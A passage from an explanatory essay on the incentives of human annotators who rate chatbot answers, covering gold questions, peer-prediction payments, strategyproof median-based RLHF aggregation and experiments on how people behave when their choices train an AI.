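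Companies can also use gold questions, which are tasks with known answers hidden among ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a company that can check only a sample of each annotator's work and pays a bonus to those who pass a statistical test. It concludes that gold questions should have almost certain answers and should look like ordinary tasks. In the paper's experiments, such questions were a better measure of how annotators were working than the usual survey checks.

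Suppose our annotator earns $2 a pair for a batch of 400 pairs, of which 20 are gold questions, and saves a dollar's worth of time on each pair she guesses instead of reading. She fails half of the gold questions she guesses and a tenth of those she reads. The company closes her account if she fails six or more. The table shows how much better or worse off she would be, on average, than if she read everything.

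| Share of pairs she skips | Value of time saved | Chance of losing the account | Net gain if the account is worth $6,000 | Net gain if it is worth $300 | Net gain at $300 with a lying cost of 40 cents a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 10% | $40 | 5% | −$197 | $28 | $12 |
| 25% | $100 | 20% | −$1,007 | $45 | $5 |
| 50% | $200 | 58% | −$3,234 | $28 | −$52 |
| All | $400 | 98% | −$5,408 | $110 | −$50 |

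If the account is worth $6,000 to the annotator, she should read every pair even if she has no conscience. If it is worth only $300, perhaps because the project is about to end or because she can easily get another account, she should skip them all. The trade in accounts therefore weakens the threat of dismissal, in addition to hiding who is working.

The last column adds a lying cost. Suppose she has to certify that she read both answers, and each false certificate feels as bad as losing 40 cents. Skipping every pair now leaves her worse off, but skipping a tenth of them still leaves her better off. Her lying cost would have to be about 84 cents a pair to make her read them all. A moderate dislike of lying may thus turn a complete shirker into an occasional one, much as some people in die-roll tasks lie by less than they could.

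The calculation also shows why gold questions should be ones that careful annotators almost always get right. If they were as hard as Wen's questions, an annotator who read everything and was wrong 43% of the time would lose her account in 92% of batches, while one who guessed would lose it in 98%. Reading would lower her risk by only six percentage points, so she would have little reason not to guess.

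But questions with near-certain answers are also the ones a chatbot is most likely to get right. If she pasted every pair into a chatbot and copied its choices, she would probably pass, and gold questions would no longer deter her. The company would then have to monitor her screen or rely on her reluctance to pass off a chatbot's choices as her own. Gold questions also wouldn't stop an annotator from favouring A for private reasons, unless the company happened to include one about tenants.

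### Paying raters to agree

Many comparisons have no known answer, so a company might pay raters for agreeing with each other instead. Suppose it pays the annotator a dollar whenever her choice matches that of another rater who saw the same pair. She knows that B gets the law right, but she expects 70% of raters to choose A because it is longer and warmer. She would then earn 70 cents on average by clicking A, 40 cents more than by clicking B.

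Raters can also easily agree without reading. If they all always clicked the left-hand answer, they would match every time and earn the full dollar, whereas honest readers disagree fairly often.

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules meant to solve this problem. These rules also score each rater against other raters' reports, but they are designed to reward only agreement that comes from looking at the same material. A simple version pays a rater a dollar when her choice on a pair of answers matches another rater's choice on the same pair, and deducts a dollar when it matches the other rater's choice on a different pair. Suppose honest raters agree 70% of the time, and a computer randomises which answer appears on the left.

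| What all raters do | Matches on the same pair | Matches on different pairs | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click the left-hand answer | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Click at random | 50% | 50% | $0 |
| Read and answer honestly | 70% | 50% | $0.20 |
| Click the longer answer | 100% | 50% | $0.50 |

The rule removes the reward for always clicking left. But raters can still earn more than honest readers by choosing the longer answer, which takes only a glance. They wouldn't have to conspire, since ratings are already associated with length and each rater might expect the others to be swayed by it. An annotator who knows she is in the minority also still loses money by answering honestly. If she prefers B on this pair but only 30% of raters choose it, clicking B costs her 20 cents on average, while clicking A earns her 20.

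More elaborate versions ask each rater to predict what the others will choose, and pay more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If raters expected only 10% to choose B and 30% did, those who chose B would earn a bonus despite being in the minority. This would help our annotator if she believed that other careful readers had noticed the legal error too. If she thought she was the only one, she would still earn more by going along with the majority. The extra predictions also take time, and a rater who doesn't understand the rule can't see that honest answers earn more.

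Any of these rules could make the data look more reliable than they are. Agreement between raters would rise, and the company might mistake this for quality when the raters had only become better at guessing each other's answers.

### Evaluators with more to lose

Experts who judge AI models face partly different incentives. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the better-paid work attracts people such as laid-off professionals and recent graduates with advanced degrees. If they have few other sources of income, they have a lot to lose if their account is closed, so they should be less inclined to skip reading the material they judge. But they also have a reason to tell the company what they think it wants to hear.

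Experiments on anonymous crowd workers are a poor guide to the behaviour of an outside organisation that tests a model for its developer, because the organisation has a reputation to protect. It also has a client with an obvious interest in the result. If it expects a damning report to raise its chance of losing a $500,000 contract by 20 percentage points, honesty costs it $100,000 on average. But if the organisation is worth $5 million and a falsely favourable report had a 5% chance of being exposed and destroying it, lying would cost $250,000 on average, and even an evaluator that cared only about money would tell the truth.

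However, an evaluator can produce a favourable report without writing a false sentence. She can choose easier tests, stop looking after the first reassuring result or describe a serious failure as an area for improvement. If the chance of being caught doing this is only 1%, the expected loss is $50,000, and slanting the report is profitable. A dislike of lying may not restrain her much, since she can defend each choice as a professional judgement, and any friendship with the developer's engineers will make that defence easier for her to believe.

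Before the tests begin, a developer could weaken the temptation by paying the evaluator in full and agreeing that she may publish whatever she finds. But she would still want the developer to hire her again. An independent body that chose and paid the evaluators would address that more directly, provided the developer had no say in the choice.

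## Raters who misreport to steer a model

An annotator may read both responses and know that B is better, but choose A because she wants the chatbot to side with tenants. Checking that she has done the reading won't reveal such strategic feedback. Some researchers therefore treat feedback as a kind of voting, in which people may misstate their preferences to get a better result. They look for training methods under which annotators would gain nothing by misreporting.

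### Rating as voting

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer with *k* raters who want different things from a model. Each rater compares *n* pairs of answers, and her utility depends on how the finished model behaves. The developer wants the model that gives the raters the highest average utility. A rater who misreports chooses between answers as if she had different preferences, hoping to get a model she likes better.

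A training method is strategyproof if no rater can expect to gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The staffer's rule in the Texas experiment is strategyproof in this sense. A method is approximately strategyproof if no rater can ever gain more than some small amount by misreporting.

A small example from the paper shows that many methods fail this test. Suppose the annotator cares only about how firmly the chatbot supports tenants, and her one colleague cares only about legal accuracy. The developer can train a balanced chatbot, which scores 0.5 on both, or a partisan one, which scores 0.75 on support and 0 on accuracy.

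| | Balanced | Partisan |
|---|---|---|
| Her true utility | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Her colleague's utility | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average if both are honest | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Her utility if she pretends to dislike accuracy | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average the developer then calculates | 0.25 | 0.375 |

If both raters are honest, the developer trains the balanced chatbot. But if she pretends to dislike accuracy as much as she likes support, the developer trains the partisan one. She could do this by choosing the less accurate answer whenever two answers support the tenant equally. A similar pretence works if the developer maximises the utility of the worst-off rater instead of the average utility.

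### One liar among many

In the worst case, a single strategic rater can do almost unlimited damage. Suppose four raters would each value an accurate chatbot at $10. A second version is inaccurate, full of bullet points and slightly friendlier. A fifth rater doesn't care about accuracy but values the friendliness at one cent. Nobody cares about the bullet points, but if she reports that they are worth $41 to her, a developer who adds up the reported values will choose the second version. The other four then lose $40 in total, while she gains one cent.

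This example works only if she can claim a preference about four times as strong as anyone else's. A strategyproof method would remove her incentive to exaggerate, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any such method can do *k* times worse than the best model. Their proof relies on a 1970s theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. If a voting rule can select three or more outcomes, doesn't use chance and is strategyproof for every possible set of preferences, it always gives the same voter whatever she wants.

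Suppose each of five raters has a favourite version of the chatbot that is worth $10 to her and nothing to the others, while all five value a compromise version at $9. A rule that always follows one rater produces $10 of value, while the compromise would produce $45. As each rater's value for the compromise approaches $10, its total value approaches five times that of the favourite. Choosing the rater at random doesn't help, because every rater would pick her own favourite.

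That is a worst case, and the loss is small when raters mostly agree. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) used four sets of real choices to calculate how much welfare would be lost if a randomly chosen person decided each question. One set contained comparisons of chatbot answers by 2,387 annotators. The loss was only a limited share of the best possible welfare in these data, although in theory it has no upper limit.

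### Averages and medians

The impossibility theorem assumes raters could have any preferences, so a developer can avoid its conclusion if their preferences have a simpler structure. Suppose five raters each say how strongly the chatbot should take the tenant's side, from 0 to 100. Their ideals are 20, 30, 40, 50 and, for our annotator, 80. Each likes the result less the further it is from her ideal, which economists call single-peaked preferences.

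| | Reports | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 20, 30, 40, 50, 80 | 44 | 40 |
| Our annotator exaggerates | 20, 30, 40, 50, 100 | 48 | 40 |

If the developer uses the average, she moves the result four points towards her ideal by claiming 100. The others have the same temptation, and if everybody exaggerates, the two who want more support claim 100, the other three claim 0, and the average is 40. Nobody can then improve the result for herself by changing her claim, but the developer learns very little about what any of them wants.

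If the developer uses the median, exaggerating doesn't change the result, because her report is still above the middle one. She could move the median only by reporting less than 40, which would move it away from her ideal. The rater with the middle report already gets the result she wants. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) credits Hervé Moulin with the general result that medians and certain variations on them are the strategyproof rules for single-peaked preferences.

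A rater whose preferences aren't single-peaked may still gain by lying. She might think a chatbot should either fight for tenants or stay neutral, and that anything in between is worse than either. But *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) finds that with an odd number of raters, *n*, she must know at least (*n* + 1)/2 of the other reports to be sure that a lie won't backfire. That means three of the other four reports in this group, or 501 of the other 1,000 in a group of 1,001.

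### Training a model on medians

A language model has many features, and the developer sees clicks instead of ideal values. Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to this setting in a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of preferences that would make a rater's actual clicks most probable.) It has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's preferences from her own clicks, as a weight for each feature of an answer. A positive weight means she likes the feature.
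2. Put a margin of error around each estimate. The margin shrinks as she compares more pairs.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights. Because the weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
4. Score every possible version of the model by the lowest value it has under any of those medians, and choose the version with the highest score. This is the pessimistic part, and it keeps the developer from relying on preferences that the clicks reveal poorly.

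The method assumes that a rater's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that the developer can train a model with any combination of them. The developer pushes each feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive, and as low as possible if that weight is negative. A rater who likes accuracy can't gain by exaggerating how much, and pretending to dislike it can only make the model worse for her.

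The limit on what she can gain by misreporting, leaving out a minor term, is

constant × coverage × √(number of features / pairs she compared).

The coverage figure is high if a rater's pairs provide little information about some of the ways the model might behave. She may be able to gain by misreporting because errors in estimating her weights can change the median, but using four times as many pairs halves the limit on her gain.

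The second assumption is strong. In the example of the balanced and partisan chatbots, our annotator gained by lying because the developer couldn't offer both full support and full accuracy. Real answers often involve such trade-offs, since a short reply has limited room for both sympathy and law. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, show how trade-offs can let voters manipulate a median. In their example, five people divide 100 units of money among three projects by taking the median vote for each project and scaling the results to add up to 100. Honest votes give 12.5, 12.5 and 75. One voter wants 20, 20 and 60, and she can get exactly this split by asking for 35, 35 and 30.

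The method can also require many comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the gap between the model's average welfare and the best possible has an upper bound with two parts. One part shrinks as the number of raters, *k*, grows, but the other is proportional to *k*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of pairs each rater compares. If the developer doubles the number of raters, each must compare four times as many pairs to keep the second part from growing, which makes eight times as many comparisons in all.

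They conclude that the method approaches the best model as raters and comparisons increase. This is true if the median preference in the population equals the average, but not if preferences are lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −5. The median is 1 and the average is −1.4, so the method will promote a feature that does more harm than good, however many raters the developer hires. Using the median protects against exaggeration by disregarding how strongly raters feel, even when they are sincere.

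### Other ways to remove the incentive

Ordinary RLHF pools all raters' clicks instead of estimating each rater's preferences separately. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this is strategyproof if honest raters always click the answer they prefer. A click records which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly, so a rater who already chooses A every time can't exaggerate. But a rater who only slightly prefers A, and would honestly choose it 60% of the time, could gain by always choosing it.

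Their result assumes that users ask the same mix of questions that the raters saw, and that the model always chooses between two answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that raters may have a reason to misreport when there are more than two, because RLHF then works somewhat like a Borda count, in which an option earns a point for every option a voter ranks below it. If A's main rival is B, our annotator can help A by ranking B below a third answer that she thinks is worse.

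Some methods reward honesty directly. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) consider workers who judge statements about things like traffic, where the truth emerges later. Their method gives more weight to workers who have been accurate, so anyone who exaggerates loses influence. The gap between its total error and that of the best worker grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. A median does worse here because it never gives the most accurate worker full weight. A company could use this approach for questions about the law on deposits, but not for how sympathetic the chatbot should be, because no later event will show the right answer.

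*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses payments instead. In a standard VCG mechanism, each person pays for the loss her report causes everyone else, which discourages exaggeration. But Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and few annotators would accept a job that charged them when their opinions changed the result.

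None of these voting methods fully solves the company's problem with our annotator. In the theory, a report is honest if it describes the model she wants. She wants one that sides with tenants, so her click on A counts as honest, and a strategyproof method gives her no reason to change it. But the company asked which answer was better, and she believes B is. A strategyproof method can stop her from exaggerating her wishes while still letting her report them instead of the judgement the company wanted.

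### Adding a lying cost

The theorems describe what a self-interested rater could gain by misreporting. They contain no evidence about how many raters would try, and they leave out the aversion to lying that the die-roll experiments suggest many people have.

Suppose the company uses the average of its raters' views, and our annotator would pay $50 to move the chatbot one point closer to her ideal. By exaggerating from 80 to 100 she shifts the average by 20/*N* points, where *N* is the number of raters. She can't simply type in 100, though. She has to click the wrong answer on, say, 40 pairs, and each false click feels as bad as losing 10 cents. She will exaggerate if

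$50 × 20/*N* > 40 × $0.10, which means *N* < 250.

| Raters | Shift in the average | Worth to her | Lying cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 points | $200 | $4 | $196 |
| 50 | 0.4 points | $20 | $4 | $16 |
| 500 | 0.04 points | $2 | $4 | −$2 |
| 5,000 | 0.004 points | $0.20 | $4 | −$3.80 |

Her influence shrinks as the company hires more raters, but her lying cost stays the same. With 5,000 raters, a lying cost of just over half a cent per click would keep her honest. (The next section turns to experiments on what people do when they know that their choices train an AI.)

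A slight aversion to lying would also prevent the most alarming manipulation. The theorem shows how much harm one liar can do, but the rater who claimed to love bullet points had almost no reason to lie. She destroyed $40 of value to gain one cent, so she would have told the truth if lying had bothered her as much as losing two cents.

### Small panels

The result is different when there are few raters. With 40, about as many as OpenAI hired for its early instruction-following model, our annotator's exaggeration would be worth $25 to her, and her lying cost would have to exceed 62 cents a click to stop her. Even a company with thousands of annotators may send its questions about tenancy law to a panel of five lawyers. Their incentive to exaggerate depends on their share of the relevant comparisons, not on the size of the whole workforce.

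Puppe and Rollmann observed groups of this size in a laboratory in Karlsruhe. They assigned each of 120 participants an ideal division of 100 units among three projects, and paid them more the closer the group's decision came to it. When the decision was the average of five votes, only about 6% of votes were honest. In the rounds where participants didn't know each other's ideals, the share of honest votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth, so people quickly learned to exaggerate.

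People may be less able to manipulate a method they don't understand. None of the Karlsruhe participants who could have gained by misreporting under the median rule worked out how to do it. Van der Straeten (2010), in *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules*, similarly reports that people vote strategically when the calculations are fairly easy, and otherwise use rules of thumb or vote sincerely. Our annotator is therefore unlikely to pretend to dislike accuracy, but she can see without any calculation that clicking A might help A.

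Experts on a panel who know each other also have a reason not to misreport, because a lawyer who keeps praising answers that get the law wrong will have to explain why to the others.

### Strong convictions

The $50 in the calculation is what a more supportive chatbot is worth to the annotator herself. If she also cares about other tenants, the stakes grow with the number of users. Suppose she believes that each point is worth one cent to each of a million tenants, or $10,000 in total, and she cares about their money half as much as her own. Each point is then worth $5,000 to her. As one of 5,000 raters, she can shift the average by only 0.004 points, but that shift is worth $20 to her, five times her lying cost.

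Hiring more raters won't deter a rater who wants to steer the model if the number of users grows just as fast. Her conviction may also weaken her aversion to lying, because a lie for a good cause is easier to excuse.

### Coordinated groups

Suppose 500 of the 5,000 raters belong to a tenants' group and all agree to exaggerate as she does. Together they shift the average by two points, which is worth $100 to each member even if she thinks only of herself. But each member's own contribution is still worth only 20 cents to her, so she would do best to let the other 499 lie. The plan will work only if members can check on one another or feel bound by their agreement. They may well feel bound, since people in Vanberg's experiment were reluctant to break a promise when dealing with the person they had made it to.

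A median protects well against such groups. Hao and Duan note that it is group-strategyproof when raters have single-peaked preferences on a single scale, so no group can misreport in a way that benefits all its members. But it doesn't protect the company from people who hold several accounts. If our annotator buys two more accounts and reports 80 from each, the reports become 20, 30, 40, 50, 80, 80 and 80, and the median rises from 40 to 50. She reports her true ideal all three times and lies only by posing as three people. Public votes on models, where anyone can take part, are open to the same trick.

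### Exaggeration as fair advocacy

The lying-cost calculation also fails if raters don't think of exaggeration as lying. A union that asks for a 10% rise when it would accept 5% is bargaining, and most people wouldn't call it dishonest. A rater who assumes everyone else exaggerates may feel that honest scores would leave her side underrepresented.

The other half of the Karlsruhe experiment suggests that this attitude is common. When Puppe and Rollmann used the median rule, honest voting was a best response in 18 of the 20 roles, provided the others were honest too. Yet only 19% of votes were honest. Participants whose vote could decide the outcome were honest 30% of the time, compared with 16% for the rest, who mostly had nothing to gain by misreporting. Those with nothing to gain should have told the truth if they disliked lying even slightly. Some participants said they had tried to irritate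 the others.

These figures understate honesty a little, because a vote counted as honest only if it exactly matched the participant's ideal. Participants were proposing how to spend money, not stating what they believed, so they may not have felt that they were lying. The beginners in Texas who chose between neutral labels behaved much the same way. A click on "A is better" is somewhere between a proposal and a statement, and a rater who sees it as a vote for the kind of chatbot she wants may feel none of the discomfort of lying.

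This attitude may persist after the rule changes. *The limits of incentives in economic matching procedures* presents field evidence that people misrepresent their preferences under a strategyproof rule even when the stakes are high. A company that switched to medians would still have to persuade its raters that exaggeration no longer helps them.

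## What people do when they know their choices train an AI

Theories of strategic feedback show what a rater could gain by steering a model, but not how many people would do it. The experiments that come closest use simple games about money, in which researchers tell some players that an AI will learn from their choices and compare them with players who aren't told this. The players make real choices and tell no lies, so these experiments measure a wish to teach the AI, which may or may not lead people to misreport.

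### Turning down money to make an AI fair

Much of this work uses the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, analysed the choices of 213 people recruited through Prolific. Each person responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other participants. About half of them learned that their answers would train an AI, which they would meet in a follow-up session. A picture of a webcam and a line of text reminded them of this in every round.

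The people who were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers, those of $3 or less. But they may have done so to earn more themselves in the follow-up session, when the bonus would rise from 5% to 15% of what a participant earned in one randomly chosen round. An AI that had learned to offer $2 more could then add up to 30 cents to their bonus. To test this explanation, Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment and added a group whose AI would make offers only to other participants.

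The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen trainer rejected unfair offers more often than a randomly chosen member of the control group. If training made no difference, the figure would be 50%. These estimates come from the published test statistics and assume that rejection rates follow a bell curve.

| Who would meet the trained AI | Number of trainers | Chance that a trainer rejected more than a control participant |
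|---|---|---|
| The trainer (first experiment) | 110 | 60% |
| The trainer (second experiment) | 127 | 67% |
| Other participants (second experiment) | 107 | 69% |

People who would never meet the AI rejected unfair offers about as often as people who would, so wanting better offers later can't be the whole explanation. Treiman and colleagues suggest that some may have hoped other participants would in turn train a fair AI for them. However, TRIADS, the university institute that helped fund the research, describes a further version in which no participant would meet the AI, and the results were much the same.

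Responders gave up little money by rejecting unfair offers. If every amount from $1 to $6 came up equally often, a responder who accepted everything could expect a bonus of 17.5 cents, and one who rejected all the unfair offers could expect 12.5 cents, so rejecting them cost at most about five cents. Even the control group rejected some of these offers.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments of this kind, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. Again, participants changed their behaviour whether or not they could benefit from the training. The researchers also invited people to play again and told them their answers would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept up their new behaviour, which the researchers interpret as a habit.

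This persistence makes it less certain that people were trying to teach the AI. Someone who rejects $2 only to train an AI should accept it once no AI is learning from the choice. Participants who kept rejecting such offers may have formed a habit, or the first session may have changed their minds about which offers to accept. The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool warns that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences" and may simply have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

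The reminders are another possible explanation. Unlike the control group, the trainers saw a webcam and mentions of training, so they may have felt watched or guessed that the researchers were interested in fairness. But if feeling watched were the main cause, we would expect the effect to fade when the training ended.

### A lesson that costs the teacher twice

In those experiments the AI was learning to make offers, so responders would reject a bad offer whether they wanted better ones or were just annoyed. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, separated these motives by having people train an AI to respond to offers. In a follow-up session, either the participants or other people would make offers to it.

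Suppose a participant rejects an offer of $2 out of $10, and the AI learns from her to hold out for $5. She loses $2 now. When she makes the AI an offer later, she can keep only $5, instead of the $8 she could have kept by teaching it to accept $2. Rejecting the offer costs her $5 in all, so anyone who thought carefully about her own interests would accept it.

Across three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers even though doing so trained the AI in a way that could cost them money. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberate calculation. The result counts against the idea that raters will carefully work out how to profit from a model.

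But refusing to put money first isn't always a gut reaction. Someone might think hard about what an AI should do, decide that it should stand up to unfair treatment, and reject the offer for that reason. Her choice would look the same as one made in a flash of irritation. The annotator who wants a chatbot to side with tenants could also be acting on either a gut feeling or a considered view. If a developer asked her to slow down, she might change a hasty choice but become firmer in a considered one.

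### Consent notices that few people read

Privacy rules increasingly require companies to tell people when their behaviour will train an AI and to ask for consent. This could change the data because people who consent differ from those who refuse, because people behave differently when they know about the training, or only because they have read about how the data will be used. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, tried to separate these explanations with two more experiments using the ultimatum game.

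In the first study, some participants could decide whether their choices would train an AI, and some could read about how the data would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in but didn't read the information. They behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

This suggests that asking for consent doesn't by itself distort the data much, at least when most people say yes, so that those who consent can't differ much from the full group. The effect of reading the information is harder to determine because participants chose whether to read it. Suppose a fifth of participants read it and rejected 70% of unfair offers, while the rest rejected 50%. If reading caused the gap, it raised the overall rejection rate from 50% to 54%. But people who care about fairness may also be more curious about how an AI will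 use their data. If the readers would have rejected 70% anyway, the overall rate would have been 54% even if nobody had read the information.

The second experiment compared brief and detailed notices. People spent about as long reading either kind and changed their behaviour about as much, so a company probably can't get people to engage with a notice just by making it longer.

These results can be reconciled with the earlier ones, in which people changed their behaviour without choosing to read anything, because those participants saw a reminder with every offer, which is much harder to overlook than a consent notice. A paid annotator is in a similar position to them, because training the model is her job and the company's instructions probably remind her of it. We therefore can't easily learn how she would have judged the same answers if she had thought her judgments would have no effect.

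### Dictators who train an algorithm

In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an unfair offer is the one being treated unfairly. People might be less keen to teach fairness when they profit from unfairness themselves. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, tested this with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money and the other has no say.

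Both players first earned 1,200 points, worth €12, by searching for sequences in grids of zeros and ones. One player, the dictator, then chose 30 times between two ways of dividing points between them. An algorithm used these choices to predict what the dictator would choose in a 31st round, and its prediction determined what both players earned in that round. Every dictator knew this in advance, including those in the baseline group, so the study tests how people behave when more depends on the training, rather than how they react to learning that their choices train an algorithm.

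| Whom the algorithm's decisions affected | Could the dictator end up in her partner's position? | Did dictators choose more generously than in the baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| The current pair only (baseline) | No | – |
| The current pair and a future pair | No | No |
| Both pairs, with extra pay for the current pair based on the future pair's earnings | No | No |
| Both pairs, with the same extra pay | Yes, with a 50% chance | Yes |

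Learning that their choices would affect strangers did not by itself make dictators more generous. A share in those strangers' earnings did not either, as long as each dictator knew that she and her partner would not swap positions. Dictators became more generous when a computer might swap the two players' extra payments, which meant they could lose from what they had taught the algorithm. They more often chose the option that gave the pair more in total, even if they got fewer points themselves. They also gave up points more often to reduce inequality, and took the selfish option less often even when they would be the poorer player whichever option they chose.

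Self-interest explains part of this. Suppose the extra payment will be either 900 points for the dictator and 300 for her partner, or 600 for each. If the positions are fixed, a selfish dictator wants the algorithm to learn to choose the first division. If there is a 50% chance that they will swap positions, she can expect 600 points on average from either division, so what she teaches the algorithm no longer affects her expected earnings from it. She still earns more now by taking the larger share. Klockmann and colleagues therefore argue that expected earnings can't explain such a large change. They suggest that uncertainty helps people to step back from their immediate interests. A dislike of risk may also explain some of the change, because a cautious dictator would rather be sure of 600 points than gamble on 300 or 900.

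People who train AI look worse here than in the ultimatum game, where they made sacrifices even when only strangers would meet the AI. But a responder who rejects $2 gives up very little and stops someone else from taking $8, whereas a dictator who splits the money equally gives up her own advantage and has nobody to be angry with. People may be quicker to teach an AI not to mistreat people in their own position than to teach it not to favour them.

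The annotator who sides with tenants is a tenant herself, so the lesson she wants to teach the chatbot would protect people like her. These results give less reason to expect a landlord in the same job to teach it to be fair to tenants. A landlord who thought she might be a tenant again one day might be more even-handed.

### One person's data among a hundred

In the baseline group, the algorithm learned from only one dictator's choices, but commercial models learn from many people. Each person's report therefore has little effect on the outcome, which is called low pivotality. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, used the same 30 choices to test whether people behave differently when their own data has less influence. The algorithm's decision in the 31st round was worth half of the players' total earnings.

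| Share of the training data that came from the dictator | Whose earnings the algorithm decided | How dictators behaved |
|---|---|---|
| All | Her own pair's | Less selfishly |
| All | Another pair's | Less selfishly |
| Half, with the rest from one other dictator | Both pairs' | More selfishly |
| 1%, with the rest from 99 other people | Her own pair's | More selfishly |

Two things could explain why people became more selfish when they had less influence. When a dictator provides all the data, she affects her own earnings through her present choices and through what the algorithm learns. If her influence on the algorithm shrinks, she may take more now to make up for it. Or she may feel less responsible for what the algorithm does, as a bystander in a crowd feels less responsible for helping.

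The dictators in the second row of the table help to separate these explanations, because they controlled the algorithm completely but could earn nothing from its decision. If money were the reason, they should have been as selfish as the people who provided 1% of the data. Instead, their choices didn't differ significantly from those of dictators who were training an algorithm for themselves. There could still be a real difference, but this is good evidence that responsibility matters. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that large datasets give people an excuse to be selfish, but even one other contributor was enough to have an effect.

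Dictators who thought that other dictators were selfish behaved more selfishly, but only when their own data affected what other people earned.

These findings complicate the advice to hire more raters. An annotator who is one of 5,000 has little to gain by exaggerating her views, but she may feel that her work hardly matters and stop reading the answers. A company should therefore want each rater to have little influence if it worries about strategic feedback, but if its concern is shirking, it should want her to feel that her ratings count.

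It might manage both by telling her truthfully what her work does. For example, it could show her an error that she and a few colleagues caught before the chatbot's users saw it. That might restore some sense of responsibility without giving her any more power over the model. But it could also encourage someone with strong convictions to try harder to steer the model.

### When an AI decides for the other player

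People may also behave differently because they are dealing with a machine. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), some participants made each decision twice, once in case the other player was a human and once in case it was an AI. The journal version, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, covers five games that test things like trust, cooperation and fairness. The AI made the other player's decision either because she had delegated it or because a random draw had assigned it to the AI. In all five games, people facing the AI made choices that reduced payoffs.

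An AI that decides for someone doesn't need money itself, but that person may lose by such choices. Other researchers found that people take this into account. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues report that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a human. Treiman's participants also rejected offers from an AI about as often as offers from people, although both kinds of partner appeared only as anonymous silhouettes, which may have made the difference less clear.

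The effect may also depend on the country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. The Americans cooperated less with an AI than with a human, while the Japanese participants treated both alike. So a result from one country's annotators may not hold for another's.

An annotator doesn't bargain with the chatbot, so we can learn little from these games about how she would rate its answers. A finding by Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal may matter more to her employer. According to Treiman and colleagues, people were more likely to cheat in a coin-tossing task when reporting to a machine than to a person. Klockmann and colleagues attribute this to people's concern for their image. An annotator usually enters her ratings on a web page, where it may seem that nobody is there to judge her. She might be more careful if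 she knew a team leader was reading some of them.

### When a lesson is also a misreport

A responder who rejects $3 gives up real money, so she hasn't misreported anything. But her choice can still mislead a developer who takes it as a sample of how people ordinarily behave. Suppose most people would accept $3 in daily life but hold out for $4 while training an AI. If the developer wants to predict the lowest offer people will accept, the AI's estimate will be a dollar too high. If he wants to know what they consider fair, these choices may be more useful than their everyday behaviour, because people often put up with treatment they think is wrong.

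In the same way, whether the annotator's click is a misreport depends on what the company has asked. She can honestly click A if the question is "Which answer should the chatbot give?", but not if it is "Which answer is better?", because she believes B is better. Her motive is the same in both cases, and she may not notice the difference between the questions. Someone who thinks of her job as training a chatbot may answer the first question even when the second is on the screen.

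A developer can reduce this confusion by asking raters separately which answer is accurate and how they want the chatbot to behave. A rater who can say directly that she wants the chatbot to support tenants has less reason to express that wish through her verdict on which answer gets the law right. The developer can then decide openly how much weight to give her wish.

Teaching can also tempt people to exaggerate. A schoolteacher may give a promising essay a lower mark than it deserves to make the pupil work harder, and an annotator might score a slightly rude answer at 1 out of 7 to make sure the model learns not to be rude. If the scale is meant to measure the answer's quality and she thinks it deserves a 4, her score is a misreport, although she may see it as good teaching. Lying aversion will do little to stop her unless the instructions make clear that the developer wants a measurement.

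Rejected offers also have an advantage over clicks as evidence of what people want. Every rejection costs the responder money, if only a fraction of a cent, so she must care at least a little about the result. A click on A costs the annotator nothing, so the developer can't tell whether it reflects a deep conviction or a passing mood.

### From dividing dollars to comparing answers

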